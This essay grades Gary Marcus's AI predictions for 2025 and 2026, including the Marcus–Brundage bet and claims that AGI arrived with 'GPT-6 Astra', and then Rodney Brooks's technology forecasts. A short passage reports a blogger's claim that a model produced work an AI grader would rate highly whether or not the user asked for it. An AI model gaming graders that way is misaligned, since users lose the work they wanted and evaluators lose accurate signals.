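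At those odds, Brundage would have to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning for the bet to be worth it to him (20,000 ÷ 22,000). In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance and Marcus 83 per cent. On their estimate, Marcus's side of the bet was worth about $16,000 to his charity (0.83 × 20,000 − 0.17 × 2,000). The two men wrote that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

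The threshold of eight makes Brundage's side harder than it may look. Even if AI manages all six of the easier tasks, it must also do two of the four hardest. Only one of those four is about checking proofs, so Brundage needs at least one prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, made with little or no human involvement. One reader objected that these tasks go well beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

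A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They should consider whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system for it. That protects Brundage from losing because a task has no commercial value, but the judges may have to guess about systems that don't exist.

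The mathematics task was the first to need changes. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage softened it to cover only proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that someone can trace back to those libraries with limited extra reading. AI would have to convert all twenty papers. The page limit for the extra reading was still "TBA". These rules leave a lot to the judges' discretion, but they are clearly better than having Marcus decide alone.

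The bet's page listed no ruling as of June 2026, and the judges have no reason to rule before the end of 2027. The evidence since the bet began is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes models completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day, which favors Brundage on code. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it, which is relevant to the video-game task. Newer models may already do better.

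Marcus's prediction for 2025 was much safer than the bet. For Brundage to win the bet, AI would have had to solve eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, though different systems could solve different tasks. The prediction would have failed only if a single system had solved five by the end of 2025. Brundage could have made the same prediction without weakening his case for 2027. Taylor graded Marcus's prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not four of the ten.

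### The medium- and low-confidence predictions

Marcus's year-end post gives no score for the other eight predictions, where he did worse.

| Tier | Prediction | What happened in 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Nobody keeps a technical lead; US and Chinese models converge and some European ones catch up | Chinese models came close; European ones stayed behind | Wrong on Europe |
| Medium | Few companies adopt o3 widely, because of its price and robustness | OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 per cent in June | Undecidable |
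| Medium | Companies remain tentative about using AI in production | Revenue of three leading AI companies grew at least fourfold | Undecidable |
| Medium | Valuations of major AI companies start to fall | OpenAI's rose from over $150 billion to $500 billion | Wrong |
| Medium | OpenAI's video generator Sora still gets physics wrong | Its successor, Sora 2, still made mistakes | Right |
| Medium | Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Marcus says it is "starting to rise" | Undecidable |
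| Low | Generative AI plays an important part in a large cyberattack | Anthropic reported that state-backed Chinese hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations | Probably right |
| Low | No model reaches "GPT-5 level" | GPT-5 came out but was no huge leap | Probably right |

Marcus hedged three of these predictions, writing that valuations "could well" start to fall, that there "could" be no GPT-5-level model and that "we may well see" a cyberattack. Taken literally, these statements are true whatever happens, so the grades above are based on whether the events occurred.

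Marcus was right about the main part of his prediction on technical leads. According to Taylor, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 scored about as well as OpenAI's o3 by the last quarter of 2025. But Marcus's prediction also included Europe, and that made it wrong. In January 2025 the newsletter writer Daniel Nest made a similar but more specific prediction, that at least three other companies would release reasoning models that matched or beat o3 by the end of the year. He graded himself correct and called the result "pretty clear-cut". Readers could check his prediction against published test scores without first having to decide what a phrase like Marcus's "roughly the same place" means.

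In his prediction about o3, Marcus named price as the main obstacle to companies adopting the model. He had good reason to, because in December 2024 he had seen an estimate that a single request might cost $1,000. The following April, OpenAI removed that obstacle by including o3 in its $20-a-month subscription. Nobody has published figures that would settle how many companies adopted it.

The GPT-5 prediction was the most interesting of the eight. Marcus moved it to the lowest tier for 2025 and left the AI community to judge whether a model had made the required leap, so OpenAI could release a model named GPT-5 without refuting him. Marcus called GPT-5 underwhelming. Cotra reports that the top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines 37 benchmarks, had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, which also suggests steady progress in 2025. Nobody polled the community, so the grade can only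 be "probably right", but the prediction was still more informative than most of the ones he was sure of.

### The list as an optimist would have written it

One reader rewrote Marcus's predictions as if he were an AI enthusiast. "No AGI this year" became "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026". The reader also wrote that a single system might solve up to four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks in 2025. In this version, driverless cars would be running in several cities, and humanoid robots might have impressive motor control, though they would not be quite as good as the robot in *The Jetsons*. AI could replace up to 5 per cent of the workforce, or possibly even 10.

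The joke works because many of the predictions set only an upper limit. Marcus's forecast for jobs would have been right whether AI replaced nobody or 9 per cent of workers. Another reader noticed this and wrote that even 5 to 10 per cent would be "massive in just one year". In the United States, 5 per cent of the labour force is more than 8 million people. The forecast therefore allowed for anything from a quiet year to the worst labour shock in decades, which gave readers little idea what to expect.

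The reader's optimistic rewrite covered ten of the seventeen high-confidence predictions. It left out the ones about hallucinations, reliability and reasoning errors, which are hard to word optimistically. It also changed the meaning of some predictions. Marcus wrote that agents would be "far from reliable" outside very narrow uses, while the rewrite said they "could function reliably in certain use cases". Marcus's wording would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to hand their office paperwork to an agent in 2025.

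### What the tiers say about calibration

Marcus gave no probabilities, so anyone testing his calibration has to supply them. One could take "high" to mean 90 per cent, "medium" 70 per cent and "low" 40 per cent, and leave out the seven undecidable predictions.

| Tier | Assumed probability | Predictions graded | Expected to be right | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 13 | 11.7 | 13 | 0.01 |
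| Medium | 70% | 3 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Low | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.36 |

On these figures Marcus was too cautious about his high- and low-confidence predictions and too confident about his medium-confidence ones, but chance could easily explain all of it. If the predictions were independent and the assumed probabilities correct, he would have a 25 per cent chance of getting all thirteen high-confidence predictions right, a 22 per cent chance of getting at most one of the three medium ones right, and a 16 per cent chance of getting both low ones right.

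The medium tier's score also depends on one disputed grade. If a grader overlooks the clause about Europe, the score rises from one in three correct to two in three, close to the expected 70 per cent.

The high-confidence tier is larger, but still too small to measure Marcus's accuracy precisely. If his own count of sixteen out of seventeen is right and the predictions are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his true success rate runs from about 71 to 99.9 per cent. The real uncertainty is wider because the predictions are not independent: at least half a dozen would have failed together if language models had suddenly become reliable. A grader would need about 180 independent predictions to have a good chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 95 per cent of the time from one who is right 90 per cent of the time, and Marcus would take almost eleven years to make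 that many at seventeen a year.

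## Marcus's predictions for 2026 against the year so far

Marcus made "six or seven" predictions for 2026, down from twenty-five for 2025, and didn't sort them by confidence. The number is vague because his last prediction was that the others would be less accurate than those he made for 2025.

The grades below are provisional. The year has not ended, and the first prediction also covers 2027.

| Prediction | Provisional grade, December 2026 | How risky was it in January? |
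|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | On course | Safe for 2026, less so for 2027 |
| Domestic humanoid robots are "all demo and very little product" | On course | Safe, though robot makers disagreed |
| No country takes a decisive lead in generative AI | On course | Safe |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI escalates | On course | Safe |
| People remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble | Failing | Risky |
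| The backlash against generative AI and deregulation grows, and AI becomes an issue in the US midterm elections | On course for the backlash; undecidable for the midterms | Fairly safe |
| His predictions do worse than those for 2025 | Undecidable until the others are settled | Safe |

### The new claims that AGI had arrived

Marcus introduced his AGI prediction as a holdover that "no longer will surprise many people", and doubted that many would publicly disagree. He was right about opinion at the time. Even Goertzel, who has spent three decades trying to build AGI, wrote in January that "we're not there yet" in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026).

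By the spring, several prominent people did disagree. In March Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. As Fortune (2026) reported, Huang added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him putting the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he was "basically 70 to 80% there".

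An essay in *Nature* also claimed that AGI had arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

The dispute grew when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought Astra qualified. Three days later, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

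The best evidence for Astra was its result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, and the best AI systems before Astra had scored about 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and lets each model decide which notes to keep as it plays. It scored 99.9 per cent on a setup that preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

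On the second setup Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. It called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

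### What would count as AGI?

Marcus's first reaction to Astra was partly a concession. In the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as finding the model "pretty impressive" and citing reports that it was "a genuine advance". He called his reaction very tentative. He most wanted to know how robust the new abilities were, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts, but not skeptics, an early look at the model.

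He was much harder on Huang, the head of Nvidia. According to Fortune (2026), he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* also quotes his objection that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters".

This is a good objection, but it also applies to Marcus's own list, which predicts that AGI will not arrive but does not define it. In September he turned to the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks as a standard. On 2 September, the day before the launch, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". A few days later, according to Business Today, he shared a ten-point definition of AGI and said that Astra met one or two of the points. If those points were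 the same ten tasks, he had conceded a little more progress within a week.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped develop a definition of AGI and then switched to the tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The criticism is fair for the tasks that call for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which hardly any human could do. But Marcus and Brundage published the list in December 2024, so he did not invent it to exclude Astra, and six of the ten tasks require only what an ordinary adult or an expert can do.

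The answer for Astra depends on the definition.

| Test of AGI | Does Astra pass? |
|---|---|
| AI can build a company worth $1 billion, if only briefly (Fridman's question to Huang) | Huang thought AI could already do this in March |
| It outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | OpenAI's launch page doesn't say so |
| It can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can (ARC Prize) | ARC Prize makes no such claim |
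| It works effectively in one domain under close supervision, and can learn, collaborate and build tools (Forrester's first stage) | Barely, according to Forrester |
| It can do the Marcus–Brundage tasks | At most one or two of the ten, by Marcus's count |

Forrester deserves some credit because it published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, and expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030. But most people would not call a system "general" if it needs close supervision and works within a specific domain.

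Marcus is graded "on course" because Astra has met neither of the two broad definitions of AGI in the table, OpenAI's and ARC Prize's. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) argues that the continuing disagreement over AGI proves it has not arrived, because nobody would still be arguing if it had. That doesn't follow, since people who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing whatever the machines can do.

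The 2027 half of Marcus's prediction is a harder test. On 31 August Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars, as he had over Musk's earlier forecast for 2025, but Musk didn't reply either time. Marcus complained that Musk had quietly pushed back the date. Marcus also carried his own AGI prediction over from one year to the next, but he told readers so, and the 2025 version had come true.

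### Reliability at 50 and 80 per cent

Marcus's 2026 list has no separate prediction about reliability, but reliability is part of his argument that benchmark scores are not proof of AGI. The measurements from 2026 mostly support him.

Huxiu reports that the length of task a model can handle alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes if the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The article attributes these figures to GPT-6, but METR also found 12 hours of human work for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures may not describe Astra.

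Some decline is inevitable, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work. A model with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a 12-hour task would then have an 80 per cent chance of finishing one of this length:

12 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours

The reported figure is less than a third of that, so the risk of failure can't be spread evenly over the hours, and the model must also be failing at a fair number of short tasks. An employer who gave it only short jobs would still have to check the results. Even if the risk were spread evenly, requiring 99 per cent success would reduce the task length to about ten minutes.

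OpenAI's own tests of Astra as an agent show fast progress from a low base. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks in real software, up from 53.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. On AutomationBench the score more than doubled, from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent, and Marcus would be unwise to assume that it will stay below 50 per cent for long.

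Higher scores didn't always make the models easier to work with. In late November, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the latest version solved extremely hard problems but often couldn't work out what the user wanted. It was also good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user had asked for it. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without question and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

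### The bubble that was supposed to have peaked

Marcus predicted that 2025 would "be known as the year of the peak bubble" and as when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He pointed to the excitement over the software company Oracle that September and expected people to see what followed as "the beginning of the end".

Others also expected trouble. In January, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called a crash "if not guaranteed, then highly likely". Faculty at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, thought 2026 might be the year when people had to ask how useful AI really was. Marcus's prediction was riskier than Transformer's because he said the peak had already passed, while Transformer expected the bubble to deflate or pop in 2026, which allowed prices to keep rising before that happened.

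The evidence available in January already counted against Marcus's claim that 2025 was the peak of the bubble. OpenAI's finance chief had confirmed that the company's annualised revenue had recently passed $20 billion. According to press reports, which are less certain, the company was raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about forty times its revenue and two-thirds more than its $500 billion valuation in 2025.

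The spending figures support his worries more than his timing. Transformer cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will need combined revenue of $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for the computing they are expected to use, and will fall $800 billion short. Technology companies had also moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets, and the cost of insuring against an Oracle default was the highest since 2009. In September Marcus reproduced a social media post saying that OpenAI had agreed to buy $750 billion of computing through 2030, but the post does not confirm that the company had done so.

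In November Marcus told CNBC that OpenAI might become "the WeWork of AI", after the office-sharing company whose value collapsed. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* lists his reasons: OpenAI kept postponing its stock market listing; the "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power and depend on outside finance, were paying more to borrow; and a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers had found limited productivity gains. He also asked what would happen to Nvidia if OpenAI had to sell itself at a discount to a company like Microsoft.

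A year after the supposed peak, Marcus was still warning mostly about what might happen, including harm to Nvidia "to the extent that people lose faith" in generative AI. Anthropic had meanwhile prepared a prospectus for a stock market listing, and the prospectus leaked in the autumn, according to thezvi's *AI #188*.

His comparison with WeWork is also hard to grade. ANSA's *Gary Marcus, 'boicottare l'IA finché le aziende non la mettono a posto'* reports that he predicted OpenAI would end like WeWork, which went bankrupt after its listing. On CNBC he stressed that WeWork never completed its initial public offering. WeWork abandoned that offering in 2019, went public through a merger in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023, so both statements have some basis. But a forced sale and a bankruptcy are different events, and he gave no date for either.

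The bubble prediction is failing if "peak" has its ordinary meaning of the point where prices are highest. Marcus has a defence, because he added that valuations "may go up before they fall". He could also argue that "will be known as" refers to how people will see it in hindsight, perhaps years from now. He could then claim success if prices collapse in 2028 and historians trace the trouble to Oracle in 2025, and say that it is too early to tell if prices don't collapse.

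### Does ordinary software make AI neurosymbolic?

Marcus's prediction that work on new approaches would grow is better supported. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes leading researchers who have left the big AI companies to work on alternatives such as neurosymbolic AI and world models, which represent how an environment works so that a system can predict what will happen in it. Before Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025, he said that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the field was back in an "age of research". Both had spoken by the time of Marcus's list or soon after, so he was predicting that a visible trend would continue. The Transformer article found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working.

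In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus discusses a February paper from Tufts University that tested robot control systems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces in the right order. A system that joined a neural network to a symbolic planner solved the three-block version in 95 per cent of attempts, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural model. It also solved a four-block version it hadn't seen before in 78 per cent of attempts, while the neural models couldn't complete it, and it used nearly a hundred times less energy. The advantage is real, but the puzzle suits a planner unusually well because its rules are few and never change.

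Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026) covers a November interview in which Marcus made a much broader claim about commercial products. He said that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming, which he counts as symbolic AI, instead of just enlarging them, and that "nobody wants to admit it". He thinks they keep quiet partly out of pride and partly because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

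A harness is the software around a model. It passes information to the model and carries out the model's instructions, such as opening a file or running a program. In March Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's harness of more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an instruction, the harness carries it out, and the model outputs the next one.

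So Marcus is right that these products contain a lot of ordinary code. But Infobae also explains that a harness differs from the symbolic AI of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote an expert's knowledge into rules. In today's products that knowledge is in the neural network, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject. If a harness is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost every product built on a language model qualifies. By Marcus's own dating, companies had also been doing this for two years before he made his prediction, so the practice alone can't show that work escalated in 2026, and the new companies and their billions are better evidence.

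While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often to "exceptional hostility", found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building them. Supporters of scaling could also claim the result, since Astra invented the shorthand while playing and the test didn't supply it. Marcus acknowledged that outsiders didn't yet know how the system worked, and without that information neither side can show that the result supports its view.

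### Politics and the national race

The backlash against AI grew, as Marcus had predicted. By the autumn, thezvi was reporting congressional hearings and continued shifts in public opinion. Marcus also campaigned for it himself, though one speaker could hardly decide the outcome. ANSA reported that at a conference in Rome on 2 November he urged people to boycott AI until the companies fixed it.

Marcus predicted that AI would be an election issue "for first time" in the midterms, but he set no threshold. One grader might accept a single candidate's advertisement, while a stricter one might want a tenth of voters to name AI among their main concerns. Transformer asked in January whether AI would "dominate" the midterms, so Marcus's prediction was more cautious. He added that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, a hedge like those in his list for 2025. In the autumn the White House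 hosted a lunch for the heads of the main technology companies, who signed a "morally binding" accord on AI safety. Trump had moved slightly towards oversight but had not distanced himself from the industry.

The grade for Marcus's prediction that no country would take a decisive lead depends on what "decisive" means. The strongest models in thezvi's November comparison were American, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Huxiu described Chinese models as catching up quickly. If a lead of some months is decisive, the United States already had one when Marcus made the prediction. Most readers would probably take a decisive lead to mean one that the other side can't close, and nobody has shown that any country has one.

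Marcus's prediction about robots is the simplest to judge. Companies still had far more demonstrations than products for the home. In September Brooks told Marcus that no deployed humanoid was anywhere near 1 per cent as productive as a person, although CATL's figures, if accurate, contradict that claim.

### How the seventh prediction protects the score

Marcus expected his predictions for 2026 to do worse, for what he called "a happy reason". He wrote that researchers had become more realistic and open-minded, which made genuine progress more likely and the year harder to predict.

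If Marcus missed just one of the other six predictions on the new list, he would score five out of six, or 83 per cent. That is below his 94 per cent for 2025, so this last prediction would come true.

| Correct among the first six | Seventh prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Wrong | 6 out of 7 |
| 5 | Right | 6 out of 7 |
| 4 | Right | 5 out of 7 |
| 3 | Right | 4 out of 7 |

At most six of the seven predictions on this list can come true. If the bubble prediction fails and the other five hold, Marcus will have the same total as if he had been right about the bubble. He published his grade for 2025 together with his list for 2026, so on the same schedule he would grade this list around the New Year. It will then be useful to check which predictions he marks as correct and whether he counts six or seven.

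## July 2026: Brooks retires his tables, and a recount of the hits

On 26 July 2026, without waiting for his January review, Brooks graded his list again in a "house cleaning" post and dropped the three long tables he had copied into every review since 2019. He explained that the remaining dates were getting sparse and that many of the technologies had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will still write a review each January and mention the old predictions as their dates come up.

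In the same post, Brooks graded seven predictions dated between 2026 and 2028 before they fell due. Three were about cars, two about robots and two about space tourism. That left 19 predictions open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime") and none with a date before 2030.

In January 2026, Brooks said he would collect eight years of comments in an archival post before removing the tables. But the July post reprints only the predictions and their coloured dates, so readers who want his reasons for an older grade have to search the January reviews.

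### The early calls on cars and robots

The prediction that is safest to score early is Brooks's claim that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5 per cent, even though buyers rushed to claim a federal tax credit before it ended that September. Manufacturers cut production in 2026. Brooks acknowledged that high petrol prices after the US–Iran war might revive demand, but he expected a rise of one or two percentage points at most.

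This is also one of his best predictions, because people who followed the market disagreed with it. A commenter on Brooks's 2018 post expected electric cars to take half of the US market by 2030. By January 2023 Brooks thought he might have been too pessimistic. Electric cars had reached 6 per cent of sales in the third quarter of 2022, up 68 per cent in unit sales from a year earlier. Growth of only 50 per cent a year would have taken the share to 30 per cent in 2026 (6 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 30), a year earlier than his prediction allowed, but growth slowed sharply.

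The prediction about parking bans is nearly as safe. Brooks had predicted that no major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area before 2027. He thought driverless cars would work better in such an area because they could coordinate with one another or through a central computer. In July 2026 he wrote that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had given this any thought. He now considers his BY date of 2031 for the same prediction "in grave danger", so this row will probably end with one hit and one miss.

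Brooks had predicted that, before 2028, robots would not help the elderly with several physical tasks or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. In support of both predictions, he argued that eight of the ten years they covered had passed without visible progress on either. He noted that even the robots that deliver food need three people for each delivery: one to load the robot, the customer to unload it, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

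This argument is much stronger for a machine that has to lift people out of bed, because a company would have to go from no reliable demonstration to a finished product in eighteen months. It would be weak for software, since Brooks could see no completely new "next big thing" in AI in January 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November.

Brooks's riskiest call is on robotaxis in fifty cities. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and he couldn't see how it would then quintuple in 2027. Outside counts put Waymo in 13 to 15 areas by November 2026, 2.6 to 3 times as many as a year earlier. The same growth in 2027 would take it to between 34 and 45. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a much smaller margin than he thought in July.

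For this prediction, Brooks counted services with remote assistance as driverless, but he still excluded Tesla's because it had employees in the front seats or in a car behind. Including remotely assisted services did not change this grade. He kept the stricter definition for his NET 2032 prediction, which would otherwise have been a miss.

| Definition of driverless | Fifty cities, NET 2028 | Free choice of stops, NET 2032 |
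|---|---|---|
| No remote assistance | On course | On course |
| Remote assistance allowed | On course | Wrong since 2024 |

A grader could reasonably use either definition, but should use the same one for both predictions. Brooks used the looser definition only where it would not lower his score.

### Five predictions for the decade to 2036

Brooks has no open date before 2030, so his next few reviews will depend mainly on five predictions he published in spring 2025. He has said that these are about whether certain things will happen between 2026 and 2035, not when.

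| Subject | Prediction, shortened | What would refute it | Can a grader resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will simulate physical systems directly instead of running general programs | A general-purpose quantum computer that does valuable work | Partly; "successful" is vague |
| Self-driving cars | Only Waymo and Zoox will decide the outcome in the US, and the rate of human intervention will decide profits | A large driverless service from another company | The first half only |
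| Humanoid robots | Their hands will remain "pathetic", and walking ones will stay unsafe near people | Skilled hands on sale, or approval to walk among people | The safety half more easily |
| Neural computation | Researchers will propose several alternatives to today's artificial neurons, with no clear winner | Leading models built on a new kind of neuron | Mostly |
| Language models | Explaining which data led to an output will be "key", and much other software will keep the models boxed in | Hard to say | Hardly |

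With the prediction about humanoids, Brooks makes explicit a view he left out in 2018. He explained in January 2024 that he had made no predictions about them because he expected them to play no significant role for at least another 25 years. Even a vaguely worded prediction is an improvement, because nobody could have graded the omission.

Brooks judges progress in quantum computing by the task that first made it famous, finding the prime factors of large numbers. Researchers at IBM factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001. By late 2024 the record for a quantum computer that runs a program in discrete steps was 35 bits, while the smallest keys in a widely used encryption method have 1,024. Brooks estimated that reaching 1,024 bits at the same pace could take another 500 years. His figures give more than 700, since 31 bits in 23 years is about 1.35 bits a year and 989 bits remain.

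The pace so far may be a poor guide to future progress, however. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called the largest number factored so far the wrong measure for now, because it will hardly move until quantum computers can correct their own errors. If so, the record could stay low for years and then jump. Brooks doubts that a new method of error correction could get from the laboratory to large-scale production within ten years, so his prediction depends much more on that doubt than on the record to date.

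Half of Brooks's prediction about cars has a clear condition for failure, because he wrote that apart from Waymo and Zoox "No one else matters." Tesla's Cybercab is already a test of this. The other half will be hard to grade unless the companies publish how often people intervene.

The prediction about neural computation is easier to resolve than it looks. Today's networks consist of units that multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and pass the total through a simple function. This design dates from 1960. Brooks expects researchers to look hard for a replacement, because training the largest models costs billions of dollars and the models are too big for a phone. In 2036 a grader can check whether the leading models still use such units. (It may be harder to agree on what counts as a new kind of neuron.)

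The language-model prediction has almost nothing a grader can test. Brooks wrote that explanations would be key to deployments that are not "annoying/dangerous/stupid", and anyone can find a deployment that fits that description. In January 2026 he cited the links in Google's Gemini as a step towards explainability. Those links let readers check an answer but don't identify the training data that led to it. The part about boxing models in is already close to true, since products such as Claude Code surround a model with a lot of ordinary software. Marcus counts the same kind of software as evidence for neurosymbolic AI, so both men could claim it as a success.

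### Brooks on why forecasts go wrong

On 1 August 2026, six days after he retired the tables, Brooks posted *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. In it he says that research, hype, deployment at scale and economic change move at different speeds, and argues that forecasters go wrong when they mistake one speed for another.

In Brooks's account, hype moves faster than research or adoption. He recalls that no bus in San Francisco advertised AI agents in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all the AI advertisements on buses were for them. Research is slow for decades, but after a solid laboratory success, major improvements may arrive every six months or so. People who see only this stage expect the technology to spread just as quickly. Brooks thinks scaling up is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, because companies have to build supply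 chains and support, and many businesses don't want to change how they work. Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, was familiar to every computer science graduate student within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

This explains the carmakers' 2017 promises well. The companies had seen cars drive themselves, and they set sale dates that left little time for further work. The explanation also supports Brooks's early predictions about robots, since a robot that nobody has reliably demonstrated can't be in wide use two years later.

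A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI might take ten years where the car took fifty. Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake" and told the reader, "You are wrong." He gave no measurements. His examples are mostly technologies that took decades, so they can't show whether newer ones spread faster.

The time scales are also hard to test, because Brooks can choose when to start counting. In the essay he says language models took sixty years of research. But when he graded his "next big thing" prediction, he traced the key idea to a paper from 2017, only six years before he said language models had taken over. Both dates are defensible, but the choice between them determines whether the technology looks slow or fast.

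A more serious weakness is that the essay explains only why forecasts are too early. Brooks's own worst errors on cars and AI were in the other direction. He put San Francisco's robotaxi service at least eight years too late and dismissed GPT-3 in 2021, and a forecaster who followed the essay would have made both mistakes.

### Recounting the 2018 predictions

The recount covers 23 dates on cars, robotics and AI. It counts each date separately because Brooks colours individual dates rather than whole rows. Most of the dates have passed, and in July Brooks called five early. The recount includes NET 2032 because Waymo's service may already have refuted it. It treats the unlabelled 2025 date for the conversational agent as a BY date because Brooks graded it as a deadline.

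Three rules give three sets of grades:

- The first takes Brooks's own verdicts. Where his comment doesn't state a grade, his colour rules supply it.
- The strict reading uses only the wording of each row in 2018 and the comment beside it, and waits until the date has come unless the prediction has already failed.
- The users' reading asks whether people who ride in the cars, talk to the chatbots or read the news would say that the event had happened. It also waits for the date.

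| Prediction | Date | Brooks | Strict | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Too optimistic | Right | Right |
| Faster lane where the cars communicate | NET 2024 | Right | Right | Right |
| First robotaxi service, with restrictions | NET 2022 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Robotaxis in ten cities | NET 2025 | Right | Right | Right |
| Driverless package delivery vehicles | NET 2023 | Right | Right | Undecidable |
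| Garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | Right | Right | Right |
| Robotaxi with free choice of stops | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing | Wrong | Wrong |
| Investors want more than deep learning | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| "Next big thing" in AI | NET 2023 | Right | Right | Right |
| | BY 2027 | Right | Open | Right |
| Press and researchers move beyond the Turing test | NET 2022 | Right | Right | Right |
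| Home robot, laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 | Right | Right | Right |
| Parcel robot, laboratory demonstration | NET 2025 | Right | Right | Right |
| Conversational agent, laboratory demonstration | NET 2023 | Right | Right | Right |
| Conversational agent, deployed | 2025 | Too optimistic | Right | Right |
| Academics doubt deep learning | BY 2017 | Right | Right | Right |
| Technical press reports its limits | BY 2018 | Right | Half right | Half right |
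| Popular press says its era is over | BY 2020 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The five early calls of July 2026 | NET 2027 and NET 2028 | Right | Not yet due | Not yet due |

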